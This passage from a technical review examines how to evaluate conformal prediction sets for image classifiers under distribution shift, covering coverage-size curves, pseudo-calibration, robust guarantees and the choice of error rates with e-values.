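For a program that acts on the set, the number of labels may matter less than what they are. Suppose a program must choose from a photograph whether to classify a mushroom as fit to eat. Eating an edible mushroom has a utility of 1, eating a poisonous one has a utility of −100, and throwing any mushroom away has a utility of 0. A set of three edible species supports eating the mushroom, while a smaller set with one edible and one deadly species supports throwing it away.

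*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a general rule of this kind, called max-min. For each action, the program finds the worst outcome among the labels in the set, then takes the action whose worst outcome is best. With 90% coverage, the result is at least as good as the chosen action's worst case for at least 90% of images. If a shift cuts coverage to 50%, the guarantee drops to 50% of images.

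The rule puts no limit on losses when the set misses the true label. If one in ten mushrooms with all-edible sets is poisonous, eating one has an average value of $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 100 = -9.1$, so throwing it away is better. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead uses average loss under the worst distribution the coverage guarantee allows.

Empty sets need their own rule. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026), which deals with a separate set of possible outcomes for each action, assigns the highest possible value to an action whose set is empty. If a program applied this convention to a single set of image labels, an empty set would give eating and throwing away the same value. This could happen often with THR under a shift.

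### A size limit fixed before the test

A practical evaluation can start from the largest set that the user can handle. Call this limit $L$. The evaluator then reports the share of images whose set is both within the limit and correct:

$$U_L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_j \in C(x_j) \ \text{and}\ |C(x_j)| \le L\,\big].$$

The remaining images fall into two groups, those whose set is within the limit but omits the true label (as an empty set does) and those whose set is too large. Both are worth reporting, because a drop in $U_L$ under a shift can come from either.

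Two hypothetical methods, each tested on the same number of images (1,000), show what the measure reveals beyond the mean set size. Method D returns four labels for 500 images and includes the correct label for 470 of them. It returns eight labels for the other 500 and includes the correct label for 430. Method E returns two labels for 800 images and includes the correct label for 740 of them. It returns 22 labels for the other 200 and includes the correct label for 160.

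| | Method D | Method E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean set size | 6 | 6 |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| At most 5 labels, correct | 47% | 74% |
| At most 5 labels, wrong | 3% | 6% |
| More than 5 labels | 50% | 20% |
| At most 10 labels, correct | 90% | 74% |

Method E is better for someone who can check five labels, and method D for someone who can check ten. An evaluator who chose the size limit after seeing the results could therefore make either method look better. Method E also returns twice as many small sets that omit the true label as method D does, which matters more if users can't overrule the sets.

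The limit on set size should come from a trial with the intended users, the real label list and the real display. The trial should show the same images with sets of different sizes and with no help. Some sets should omit the true label, at about the rate expected under the shift. The limit is then the largest size at which users, in the time available, are still more accurate with the set than without it.

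Published averages rarely determine $U_L$, the share of sets that contain the true label and have at most $L$ labels. If the mean set size is $\bar s$, at most a share $\bar s/(L+1)$ of sets can have more than $L$ labels, so $U_L$ lies between coverage minus that share and coverage. CLIP's THR sets on ImageNet-R averaged 3.38 labels with a coverage of 0.893, so for a limit of ten labels, $U_{10}$ could be anywhere from 59% to 89%.

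$U_L$ also counts a correct set of one label the same as a correct set of $L$ labels. THR, APS and RAPS all add labels in order of probability, so a correct set of at most $L$ labels must have the true label among the base model's top $L$. Always returning the top $L$ labels therefore gives the highest $U_L$ these methods can reach. On ObjectNet, the top-three sets had a $U_3$ of 95.0% and the RAPS sets at most 94.1%, yet people did better with the RAPS sets. Adding $U_1$, the share of sets that contain only the true label, helps correct for this.

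The measure also leaves out the user's skill at choosing from the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers two extreme users. One always recognises the true label if it is in the set, so this user's accuracy equals coverage, which is 90% for both invented methods, D and E. The other picks from the set at random and would be right 17% of the time with D and 38% with E.

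A hard cut-off on set size is also crude. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, sets of 30 labels were still useful for some pictures. Five breeds of terrier may also be easier to work with than five unrelated objects. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) tested broader category names as an alternative to long lists, with its own authors as judges. On images, they preferred ordinary sets when these were small, and broader names when they were unsure or the classes were very similar. Very general names such as "object" were of little use, even though they take up only one line.

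## Comparing methods at equal coverage

Even when an evaluator knows how many labels a user can handle, choosing a method is hard because methods rarely reach the same coverage. If one method has 86% coverage with 25 labels per set and another has 84% with 20, the evaluator can't tell from these figures alone whether the first has a better conformal score or only a looser threshold.

Methods with higher coverage often have larger sets, which makes it hard to compare methods by set size alone. Siahkali and colleagues compared five methods that use no labels from the shifted images, testing them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three strengths of shift for each. In all nine settings, for any two methods, the one with higher coverage also had larger sets.

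Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, set thresholds for 90% coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied them to the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Coverage fell to 64% with APS and to 38% with THR and RAPS, which return smaller sets than APS. As with Kasa and Taylor's results on ImageNet-R, the higher coverage of APS doesn't show which score needs fewer labels per set at equal coverage.

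### Dominance and the coverage-size curve

One method *dominates* another if its coverage is at least as high and its sets are no larger, and it is strictly better on one of the two. For Kasa and Taylor's ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, THR dominates RAPS, with slightly higher coverage and slightly smaller sets. Tightening the THR threshold until its coverage matched that of RAPS could only remove labels, so THR would also have smaller sets at equal coverage.

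When neither method dominates, an evaluator can compare their *coverage-size curves*. A curve contains every pair of coverage and set size that one score can produce on one test set:

1. Compute the score of every label for every shifted test image.
2. Move the threshold from its strictest to its loosest value, and record coverage and average set size at each step.
3. Find the two neighbouring points on either side of the target coverage, and interpolate the set size between them.

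Suppose one threshold gives 78% coverage with an average of 4 labels per set, and the next gives 83% with 6. Linear interpolation gives a size of 4.8 labels at 80% coverage. A user could achieve this coverage and size, on average, by applying the stricter threshold to a random 60% of images and the looser one to the rest.

Computing the set size at each threshold requires only unlabelled images, but computing coverage also requires the true labels. Researchers can therefore use the curve to evaluate a method once they have labels, but not to choose a threshold for new images without them.

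Errors in measured coverage cause errors in the interpolated set size. At the mildest CIFAR-100 shift, SplitCP had 75.4% coverage with an average of 4.5 labels per set, and oracle recalibration had 79.6% with 5.8. Between these two points, an error of one percentage point in coverage changes the size by about 0.3 labels. Evaluators should compute both methods' size-coverage curves from the same images and resample those images to see how much the difference in size varies. The curves can cross, so a score that gives smaller sets at 80% coverage may give larger ones at 95%.

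### Methods that share a curve

Some methods respond to a shift by multiplying all THR scores on the test images by one number $u > 0$ and keeping the threshold $\tau$. A label then enters the set if

$$u\,\hat p(y \mid x) \ge \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \hat p(y \mid x) \ge \frac{\tau}{u}.$$

Doubling every score while keeping the threshold at 0.11 gives exactly the sets that SplitCP would return with the original scores and a threshold of 0.055. This moves the method to a different point on the same THR curve. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores also leaves the curve unchanged. Similarly, many papers use $-\log \hat p(y \mid x)$ and accept labels at or below a threshold $q$, which is the same as THR with a threshold of $e^{-q}$.

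All methods with the same base model and score therefore lie on one curve and differ only in where their thresholds fall on it. ECP, which enlarges sets when the base model's probabilities are widely spread, multiplies the scores by one factor for the whole test set, as does WQLCP. Yilmaz and Heckel describe the general task as finding the error rate $\beta$ at which SplitCP, calibrated on the original images, would reach the target coverage on the new ones.

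A method leaves the curve if it changes the base model or the score, or if it treats some images differently from others, for example by using a factor that varies by image or a separate threshold for each class. Recomputing the factor for every batch gives different batches different thresholds, so the pooled result can also leave the curve.

Each method therefore needs two results: the set size at the target coverage, which measures the quality of its curve of set size against coverage, and the coverage gap at its own threshold, which measures how well it chose that threshold. If two methods have the same curve, only the second result can differ.

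### Source-tuned pseudo-calibration

The method that Siahkali and colleagues propose, source-tuned pseudo-calibration, is a good test of this separation. Simple pseudo-calibration sets too strict a threshold because it trusts the base model's top labels. The new method replaces some of those labels with random ones:

1. Choose a cut-off for entropy. Images below it keep the base model's top label, and images above it get a label drawn at random from the whole list.
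2. Try 30 cut-offs on the original images. For each one, compute a threshold from these invented labels and measure its coverage on separate original images with true labels.
3. Keep the highest cut-off that reaches the target coverage, because it randomizes the fewest labels.
4. Apply that cut-off to the shifted images and compute the final threshold from their invented labels.

A random label usually fits its image badly, so it loosens the threshold. The method still uses the margin as its score, so it moves along the margin's curve of set size against coverage.

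The next table shows the average number of labels per set, first at each method's own threshold (with coverage in brackets) and then at exactly 80% coverage. The 80% figures come from a repeat of the experiment that used separate images for tuning, calibration and testing.

| Shifted images | Source-tuned | ECP | WQLCP | Source-tuned at 80% | ECP at 80% | WQLCP at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
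| MNIST, middle shift | 2.65 (76%) | 3.21 (80%) | 8.82 (99%) | 3.11 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-10, middle shift | 3.84 (91%) | 1.18 (61%) | 5.02 (95%) | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-100, mildest shift | 15.23 (93%) | 17.30 (95%) | 37.88 (99%) | 6.01 | 5.44 | 5.44 |
| CIFAR-100, strongest shift | 24.56 (86%) | 20.47 (84%) | 46.12 (95%) | 17.34 | 15.91 | 15.88 |

ECP and WQLCP give very different results at their own thresholds but almost identical results at equal coverage, as expected, because both use THR scores. Across the nine settings, each method's matched set size was within 0.04 labels of oracle recalibration with the same score, except that WQLCP has no matched size in one setting, apparently because no error rate in the sweep brought its coverage down to 80%.

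Matching coverage can also reverse a ranking by set size. At the mildest CIFAR-100 shift, source-tuned pseudo-calibration had smaller sets than ECP when each method used its own threshold, but larger sets at 80% coverage. Switching between the margin and THR changed set sizes at matched coverage by about 10% at most, far less than the choice of threshold did.

Siahkali and colleagues also explain the coverage obtained with the source-tuned threshold. By design, about 80% of the prediction sets contain the invented label. Coverage of the true labels equals that percentage, plus the share of images whose set contains the top label but not the invented one, minus the share whose set contains the top label but not the true one. In eight of the nine settings, the added share was about 20 percentage points, while the subtracted share ranged from 7 to 47. The subtracted share depends on the true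 labels, which are unavailable to the method, so coverage exceeded the target on CIFAR-100 but reached only 53% at the strongest MNIST shift.

The paper proves that randomizing labels never gives lower coverage than simple pseudo-calibration. It also gives a lower bound on coverage, assuming that class proportions stay the same and that the images within each class change by a limited amount. The bound is loose. At the mildest CIFAR-100 shift, it guarantees about 36% coverage, while the measured coverage was 93%.

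On CIFAR-10.1, a re-collection of the CIFAR-10 test set, the source-tuned method had 92% coverage with an average of 2.3 labels per set, and ECP had 71% with 1.0. Oracle recalibration reached the 80% target with 1.35. Siahkali and colleagues correctly point out that their method had the smallest sets among those that reached the target, but that comparison reflects where each method set its threshold.

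The ImageNet-C results show how costly a loose threshold can be with 1,000 labels. With a ResNet-50, a 90% target, and three corruptions at five severities each, the averages were:

- source-tuned pseudo-calibration: 99.2% coverage with 508 labels
- WQLCP: 99.2% with 469 labels
- ECP: 82.4% with 45 labels
- oracle recalibration with the margin: 145 labels at the 90% target

Siahkali and colleagues attribute their method's huge sets to the many uncertain images, since a label drawn at random from 1,000 typically ranks far below the top. These averages don't show whether ECP has a better curve, because an average coverage of 82% can combine nearly 90% on mild fog with much less on heavy noise. An evaluator should match coverage separately for each corruption and severity before averaging the set sizes. On ImageNet-R, uncertainty about ECP's label list makes comparison difficult.

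### Three reference points

*Oracle recalibration* uses labelled shifted images, so its result falls where the curve crosses the target coverage, apart from chance variation. The resulting set size isn't a lower limit for all methods, because a different score can give smaller sets. At the strongest CIFAR-100 shift, sets after oracle recalibration averaged 17.3 labels with the margin and 15.9 with THR.

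*Top-k sets* contain the $k$ most probable labels for every image. Their coverage is the share of images whose true label ranks among the top $k$, and they require no threshold. If a score produces larger sets on average than top-k sets at the same coverage, varying the set size saves no labels. With $k = 1$, coverage equals accuracy, which was 45.9% at the mildest CIFAR-100 shift. Returning the top label for a random 80% of those images would give 36.7% coverage. Simple pseudo-calibration also returned about 0.80 labels per image but reached 41.8% coverage, because it withheld the top label where the margin was small.

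A *random set* consists of $k$ labels drawn at random from the full list of $K$, ignoring the image. It contains the true label with probability $k/K$, whatever the shift. On MNIST, which has ten labels, WQLCP covered 96.9% at the strongest shift with sets averaging 8.9 labels, only 7.9 points above the 89% that random sets of that size would cover. Oracle recalibration covered 80% with 5.5 labels, 25 points above the 55% for random sets.

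### Methods with guarantees against bounded shifts

Some methods promise the target coverage for every shift up to a chosen size. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, measure that size by comparing how common each score value is among shifted and unshifted images. For true-label scores with distribution $P_0$ before the shift and $P$ after it, the chi-square divergence is

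$$D(P \,\|\, P_0) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{dP}{dP_0}-1\right)^{2}\right].$$

The user picks a radius $r$, and the method protects against every distribution with $D \le r$. The worst such distribution makes the images outside the threshold more common. Cauchois and colleagues prove that guarding against it only requires an ordinary threshold at a stricter level $\beta$, which solves

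$$\beta - \sqrt{2r\,\beta(1-\beta)} = 1-\alpha .$$

For a 90% target and $r = 0.01$, $\beta$ is about 93.5%. The robust method is then equivalent to SplitCP with a 6.5% error rate, apart from a small correction for the size of the calibration set. If no scores tie, every threshold looser than SplitCP's also corresponds to some radius. Chi-square robust sets therefore lie on the curve of their score.

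Labelled shifted images can show that an assumed radius is too small. If coverage at one threshold falls from $\beta$ to $z$, the divergence must be at least $(\beta-z)^2/\big(2\beta(1-\beta)\big)$. The ResNet-50's drop from 0.90 to 0.81 on ImageNet-V2 implies a radius of at least 0.045, and its drop to 0.50 on ImageNet-R implies at least 0.89. To guarantee 90% coverage at those radii, the threshold would have to cover about 96% and 99.5% of unshifted images, respectively. Kasa and Taylor's sets already averaged 32 labels at a 99% target on ordinary photographs, so a guarantee that held at the ImageNet-R radius would require large sets even when no shift occurred.

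Nobody knows the right radius in advance, so Cauchois and colleagues estimate it from the calibration images. They search along random directions in feature space for large groups of images with low coverage, then loosen the threshold until the worst group reaches the target coverage in most directions. This assumes that future images will be no harder than the hardest groups in the calibration set.

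In 2020, Cauchois and colleagues ran experiments with a ResNet-50 in which SplitCP covered 80% of ImageNet-V2 at a 90% target and 88% of a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set at a 95% target. Their robust sets had higher coverage on both, and they describe these sets as not substantially larger than the SplitCP sets. The robust sets use the score $-\log \hat p$, so they lie on the THR curve, and their extra coverage comes entirely from a looser threshold.

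One of their simulations, which predicts a number instead of a label, seems to contradict this because the robust method has higher coverage even at equal interval width. But the simulation varies the quality of the score, so the intervals of equal width come from different scores, whereas intervals of equal width from the same score would be identical.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the chi-square approach for treating changes in the images and changes in the relation between images and labels as one shift. It proposes handling them separately to get smaller sets.

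Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift with two numbers. Every score may move by up to $\varepsilon$, and in addition a share $\delta$ of the images may take any score at all. This allows score values that never occurred in calibration, which the chi-square bound doesn't. The method takes the threshold for a coverage of $1-\alpha+\delta$ and adds $\varepsilon$:

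$$q_{\text{robust}} = \text{Quantile}(1-\alpha+\delta) + \varepsilon .$$

If the shift stays within these bounds, coverage with $n$ calibration images is at least

$$\frac{\lceil n(1-\alpha+\delta)\rceil}{n+1} - \delta ,$$

which is very close to $1-\alpha$ for large $n$. If $\delta$ is as large as the error rate, the freely moving images can use up all the permitted misses, and no useful threshold exists.

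With $-\log \hat p$ as the score, adding $\varepsilon$ divides the THR threshold by $e^{\varepsilon}$. In the harshest test by Aolaritei and colleagues, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the method divides the threshold for 95% coverage by 7.4.

In tests on MNIST and ImageNet, random noise was added to the pixels and up to 5% of the labels were replaced with neighbouring ones. SplitCP's coverage fell below the 90% target, while the Lévy-Prokhorov and chi-square sets stayed at or above it. The Lévy-Prokhorov sets were about as large as the chi-square sets on ImageNet and much smaller on MNIST. All three methods used the same score, so the smaller sets on MNIST mean that the Lévy-Prokhorov threshold gave coverage closer to 90%.

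The settings also depended on the tests. Aolaritei and colleagues tuned the chi-square radius for each shift. For their own method, they set $\varepsilon$ to twice the noise level throughout. They chose this value because it worked and the theoretical one was too loose.

On iWildCam, a grid search over $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ found combinations that gave 90% coverage with prediction sets of about 7 of the 182 possible labels. Choosing those combinations required labels from the new cameras, so this set size is in effect an oracle recalibration result.

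Yilmaz and Heckel object to worst-case methods in general because natural shifts are hard to describe mathematically, and because a threshold chosen for a severe shift gives unnecessarily large sets under a mild one. An evaluation should therefore include mild shifts and unshifted images, and report how far coverage exceeds the target on both.

### No useful finite-sample guarantee under unknown covariate shift

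Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image stays the same. If the evaluator knew how much more or less common each kind of image had become, reweighting the calibration images would restore the coverage guarantee. In *Prediction sets adaptive to unknown covariate shift*, Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023) study the case where these changes in frequency are unknown and only the original images have labels.

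They consider methods that promise, with confidence $1-\alpha_{\text{conf}}$, to miss at most a share $\alpha$ of the true labels on the new data. The promise must hold for a finite sample and for every possible covariate shift. They prove that any such method must satisfy

$$P\big(y \notin C(X)\big) \le \alpha + \alpha_{\text{conf}}$$

for almost every possible outcome $y$, where $X$ is a new input. With an error rate of 10% and a confidence of 95%, almost every outcome must be in at least 85% of the sets, including outcomes that never occur.

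The theorem covers continuous inputs and outcomes. Qiu and colleagues state that a similar result holds for discrete labels but don't give its exact form. If it takes the same form, the prediction sets of a classifier with 1,000 labels would need to contain at least 850 labels on average, hardly better than choosing labels at random.

The proof builds on work by Shah and Peters on how hard it is to test conditional independence. Roughly, continuous inputs can differ in details too fine for any finite sample to reveal, and the labels may depend on those details. Assuming covariate shift therefore adds almost no restriction that the data could test. This result holds even when the relation between labels and images is fixed, whereas Han and colleagues' fox example needed that relation to change.

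The theorem doesn't imply that every method fails on every covariate shift. It doesn't apply when the ratio is known, when a method assumes a limit on the size of the shift, as the robust methods do, or when a method gives up the finite-sample guarantee. Qiu and colleagues' method is an example of the last case. It estimates the miss rate at each candidate threshold from labelled original data and unlabelled new data, and its guarantee becomes accurate only as the sample grows.

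Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift applies to image data. Qiu and colleagues count changes in colour and lighting as examples of it, but Yilmaz and Heckel consider it poorly defined for complex image datasets.

### Combined scores and their exchange rates

An evaluator who wants a single ranking may subtract a penalty for set size from coverage, which means choosing how many points of coverage to deduct for each extra label. At the strongest CIFAR-100 shift, source-tuned pseudo-calibration had 1.95 percentage points more coverage than ECP and 4.09 more labels per set, so it ranks higher only if the penalty is below 0.48 points per label. The same penalty would mean something quite different on MNIST, where a set can hold at most ten labels.

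Dividing set size by coverage favors very small sets, although it seems to avoid the need to choose a rate. On the same images, the ratio is 28.5 for source-tuned pseudo-calibration, 24.3 for ECP, and 3.1 for simple pseudo-calibration. Simple pseudo-calibration would therefore rank best by a wide margin, even though its coverage is only 26%.

A pass-or-fail rule treats any shortfall from the target coverage as worse than any increase in set size. Siahkali and colleagues apply such a rule when they highlight the least conservative label-free method that reaches the target. At the strongest CIFAR-10 shift this was WQLCP, with 84.6% coverage and an average of 5.75 labels per set. Their own method averaged 4.84 labels but missed the 80% target by 1.6 points. Its coverage changed by about 3 points when they retrained the classifiers, so chance can decide whether a method passes. Anyone who combines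 coverage and set size into one score should state the exchange rate between them and the range of rates over which the same method scores best.

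## Choosing the error rate and other settings

"Tuning the error rate α" can mean three things. An evaluator may fix α before the test, based on how harmful a miss would be. A user may change it after seeing that the sets are too large, or someone may lower it until coverage on a shifted test set reaches 90%. The results look alike in a table, but only the first approach preserves the original guarantee for unshifted images.

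### Setting the error rate from the cost of a miss

A lower error rate means fewer misses and more labels for somebody to check. If a miss costs $M$ and checking one label costs $c$, the average cost per image is

$$M\alpha + c \cdot \text{set size}(\alpha),$$

and the best error rate is the one that minimises it.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Kasa and Taylor's prediction sets averaged about 2 labels at a 90% target and 32 at 99%. Per 100 photographs, the stricter target adds about 3,000 labels and prevents nine misses, or roughly 335 extra labels for each miss prevented. If checking a label takes one second, 99% is better than 90% only when a miss creates more than five or six minutes of work. A target in between may be better than both.

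The sizes in this calculation should come from tuning images that the evaluator doesn't use for calibration or testing.

### Lowering the error rate until the shifted images are covered

In the invented example below, the threshold is calculated from 99 calibration images. At an error rate of 10%, it is the tenth-lowest score, 0.11. The threshold falls to 0.06 at an error rate of 6% and to 0.03 at 3%. The first three rows use the 20 test images from the opening section, in which fog or blur had halved or quartered the probability of the true label. In the last row, 16 images are unaffected and four have lost nearly all of their true-label probability because the base model is confident of a wrong label.

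| True-label probabilities | Lowest values | Coverage at α = 10% | At α = 6% | At α = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 0.05, 0.09, 0.15 | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Halved | 0.025, 0.045, 0.075, 0.10, 0.13 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Quartered | 0.0125, 0.0225, 0.0375, 0.05, 0.065, 0.085, 0.1125 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Four lost | 0.001 (four times), 0.05, 0.09, 0.15 | 70% | 75% | 80% |

An error rate of 6% brings the halved probabilities back to 90% coverage but leaves the quartered ones at 80%. An error rate of 3% brings the quartered ones back to 90% but makes the sets for the halved ones larger than necessary. The last two rows have the same coverage at α = 10%, yet an error rate of 3% restores 90% coverage in only one of them. The coverage gap at one error rate therefore doesn't determine which error rate would close it.

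Real corruptions differ by much more than this. In Kasa and Taylor, the coverage of THR with a ResNet-50 ranged from 0.871 under the mildest brightness change to 0.073 under the harshest contrast change. An error rate low enough to restore coverage under the contrast change would make the sets far too large under the brightness change.

Filling in this table requires labels for the shifted images. Lowering α until coverage on those images reaches 90% therefore amounts to oracle recalibration, and the resulting 90% is not evidence of robustness.

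### How the error rate changes the apparent damage

The size of the gap also depends on the target. For the quartered probabilities, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points at α = 10% to 14 at 6% and 7 at 3%, though the images are the same. The *error ratio*, which is the measured miss rate divided by α, hardly changes. It is 3.0, 3.3 and 3.3 at these three targets.

For the four lost images, the gap stays close to 20 points (20, 19 and 17), while the error ratio rises from 3.0 to 4.2 and then 6.7. This rise suggests that some true labels have probabilities so low that no reasonable threshold would include them. Testing only one error rate would not have distinguished the two shifts.

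An experiment with *conformal training* shows how small a serious loss can look. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for giving the true label a high probability, and the prediction sets come afterwards. Conformal training, which Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (2022), makes the sets part of the training:

1. Split each training batch in two.
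2. Compute a threshold $\tau$ from one part and form prediction sets for the other.
3. Penalise large sets, and penalise sets that omit the true label.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the two penalties.

Step 4 needs quantities that change smoothly, whereas a label is either in a set or not. The method therefore gives each label $k$ a degree of membership between 0 and 1,

$$E_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(x,k)-\tau}{T}\right), \qquad \text{size penalty} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k E_k - \kappa\Big),$$

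where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, a small $T$ makes membership nearly all-or-nothing, and $\kappa = 1$ means that a single-label set costs nothing. These smooth sets carry no guarantee, so the finished network still needs ordinary calibration.

In 2023, Kasa and Taylor reset the final layer of a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, then trained one version in the ordinary way and another with conformal training. They calibrated both at a 99% coverage target.

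| | Accuracy | Coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.9% | 0.99 | 32.2 |
| ImageNet, conformal training | 72.4% | 0.99 | 29.9 |
| ImageNet-V2, ordinary training | 64.7% | 0.97 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-V2, conformal training | 60.5% | 0.97 | 47.0 |

On ImageNet-V2, the miss rate tripled at a 99% target, from 1% to 3%, but only about doubled for a similar ResNet-50 at a 90% target. This happened even though coverage fell by only two percentage points at the 99% target, compared with nine at the 90% target. Someone who chose 99% because misses are very harmful therefore gets three times as many misses as intended, along with sets of about 50 labels.

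Conformal training didn't protect coverage. Its prediction sets were 7% smaller on both test sets, but its accuracy was more than four points lower. The size reduction on ImageNet-V2 is also uncertain, because two coverages that round to 0.97 can differ by almost a full point. On ordinary ImageNet, each additional point of coverage between 90% and 99% added more than three labels on average, and probably adds more near 99%. The 3.8-label reduction on V2 could therefore come from slightly lower coverage.

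Evaluators should fix several error rates in advance, such as 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%, name one as the main rate, and report the gap, the error ratio and the set size at each. Evaluating low error rates requires many images. At α = 1%, with 25,000 calibration images and 10,000 independent test images, the error ratio on an exchangeable test set would be about 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.12. With 1,000 calibration images the standard deviation grows to about 0.33, and with fewer than 99 every prediction set has to include every label.

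### Changing the error rate after seeing the sets

The standard conformal guarantee holds only for an error rate chosen without looking at the data. In *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe a doctor who asks for 99% coverage and gets a list of seven diagnoses. At 98% the list would have three, and most people would take the shorter one. Gauthier et al. compare this choice to p-hacking, which means adjusting a statistical analysis after seeing the data until the result is good enough.

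Suppose 1,000 photographs include 100 hard ones. At α = 1%, the sets miss the true label on 2 easy and 8 hard photographs, and at α = 2% they miss it on 4 easy and 16 hard ones. A user starts with the 1% sets and switches to 2% for the hard photographs because their sets are large. The user then has 2 + 16 = 18 misses, an error rate of 1.8%, although the chosen error rates average only 1.1%. On the hard photographs, the user expects 98% coverage but gets 84%.

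Switching between α = 1% and α = 2% from image to image can never cause more misses than using 2% throughout, because every set at 2% lies inside the set at 1%. Someone who decides in advance never to go above 2% therefore still has a 98% guarantee overall. It is unsafe, however, to quote the error rate chosen for each image as though it held for that image, or to average those rates and quote the average.

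### One error rate for all later images

The user in this example chose a rate for each photograph. Evaluations more commonly use a single error rate for all later images, chosen after comparing average set sizes at many rates. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) keeps the coverage guarantee valid after this choice by making it hold for every error rate at once.

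The method relies on a classical result about samples. For any threshold, the share of calibration images whose true label it rejects is an estimate of the true miss rate. With confidence $1-\delta$, none of these estimates, at any threshold, is too low by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

To guarantee an error rate of at most α, the method picks a threshold that excludes at most a fraction $\alpha-\varepsilon$ of the true labels in the calibration data. The user may then compare the set sizes for all values of α before choosing one. With 25,000 calibration images and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.009, so guaranteeing 90% coverage requires about 90.9% coverage on the calibration images. With 1,000 images, $\varepsilon$ is 0.043.

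A fixed margin of 0.009 has little effect at α = 10% but a large one at α = 1%, where it lets the threshold reject only 0.14% of calibration images. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla therefore prefer a band by Dümbgen and Wellner that is narrower at both ends. They tested the fixed margin and this band on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten classes, with 10,000 calibration images. Both methods kept coverage above the target at every error rate, but the Dümbgen–Wellner band gave smaller sets with coverage closer to the target.

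In the same experiment, raising α above 13% did not change the sets, because every method already returned only the classifier's top label. The sets were built with an APS-type score and always included that label. It was correct for 88% of the test pictures, so coverage stayed at 88%.

They also mention a simpler remedy: choosing α by the average set size on a third group of images, the tuning images, which are separate from the training and calibration images. In their version, the trial sets still use thresholds from the calibration images, so the choice of α isn't fully independent of those images. An evaluator can avoid this by computing the trial thresholds from tuning images too and using the calibration set only after α is final. ImageNet has enough validation images for that. The average set size on new images will then be close to the chosen size but not equal to it.

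### A different error rate for each image

The band doesn't help the doctor, who decides patient by patient. For that, the guarantee has to come from *e-values*, which compare sizes of scores instead of ranks. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1. With $S = -\log \hat p$ as the score, the version that Gauthier, Bach and Jordan use is

$$E = \frac{S(\text{new image, true label})}{\text{average of all } n+1 \text{ true-label scores}} .$$

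If the images are exchangeable, this averages exactly 1. The prediction set contains every label whose value, computed in the same way, is below $1/\alpha$. A set that misses the true label therefore has $E \ge 1/\alpha$. This holds for whatever $\tilde\alpha$ the user picks for that image, even after looking, so

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{miss}]}{\tilde\alpha}\right] \le \mathbb{E}[E] \le 1 .$$

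*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduced this result into conformal prediction.

The inequality can hold even when the miss rate is higher than the average $\tilde\alpha$. In the example with 1,000 photographs, two misses at $\tilde\alpha = 0.01$ count 100 each and 16 misses at 0.02 count 50 each. The total is 1,000, or exactly 1 per photograph, so the inequality holds, but the miss rate is 1.8% and the average $\tilde\alpha$ is 1.1%. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, need an approximation to conclude that coverage is at least one minus the average $\tilde\alpha$, and it is good only when $\tilde\alpha$ varies little from image to image. They also derive an exact guarantee of a similar kind.

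In their backward method, the user caps the set size, for example at three labels, and the method finds the smallest $\tilde\alpha$ that keeps the new image's set within the cap. It estimates the average $\tilde\alpha$ by treating each calibration image in turn as if it were new. On CIFAR-10, coverage was above one minus the average $\tilde\alpha$ at caps of one, two and three labels. But each coverage was measured on 200 test images, so the standard error is about two percentage points when coverage is 91%.

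The e-values add little when the cap is the same for every image. Each set is then the base model's top labels up to the cap, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that counting how often these sets miss the true label on calibration images estimates coverage directly. In their example of classifying breast tumours as benign or malignant, ordinary sets at α = 2% contained both labels in 33 of 200 runs. A cap of one label removes these unhelpful sets, but the result is an ordinary classifier with an estimated error rate. The method is more useful when the cap depends on the data. In one version, the cap ranged from one to three labels, depending on how varied the labels of the 20 nearest calibration images were.

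*Adaptive Coverage Policies* replaces the cap with a penalty on the error rate. A small neural network chooses $\tilde\alpha$ for each image by minimising set size plus $\lambda\tilde\alpha$. At $\lambda = 50$, raising the error rate by one percentage point adds as much to this sum as half a label. The next table gives the average set sizes on CIFAR-10, with 100 calibration images and 100 test images in each of five runs. The fixed error rates equal the average $\tilde\alpha$ of the adaptive method.

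| Method | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-values, rate chosen per image | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| E-values, one fixed rate | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.92 |
| SplitCP, same fixed rate | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.18 |

Choosing the error rate per image made the e-value sets smaller, but they were still 26% to 38% larger than SplitCP's. The extra labels probably increased coverage somewhat, so the comparison doesn't show which method gives smaller sets at equal coverage.

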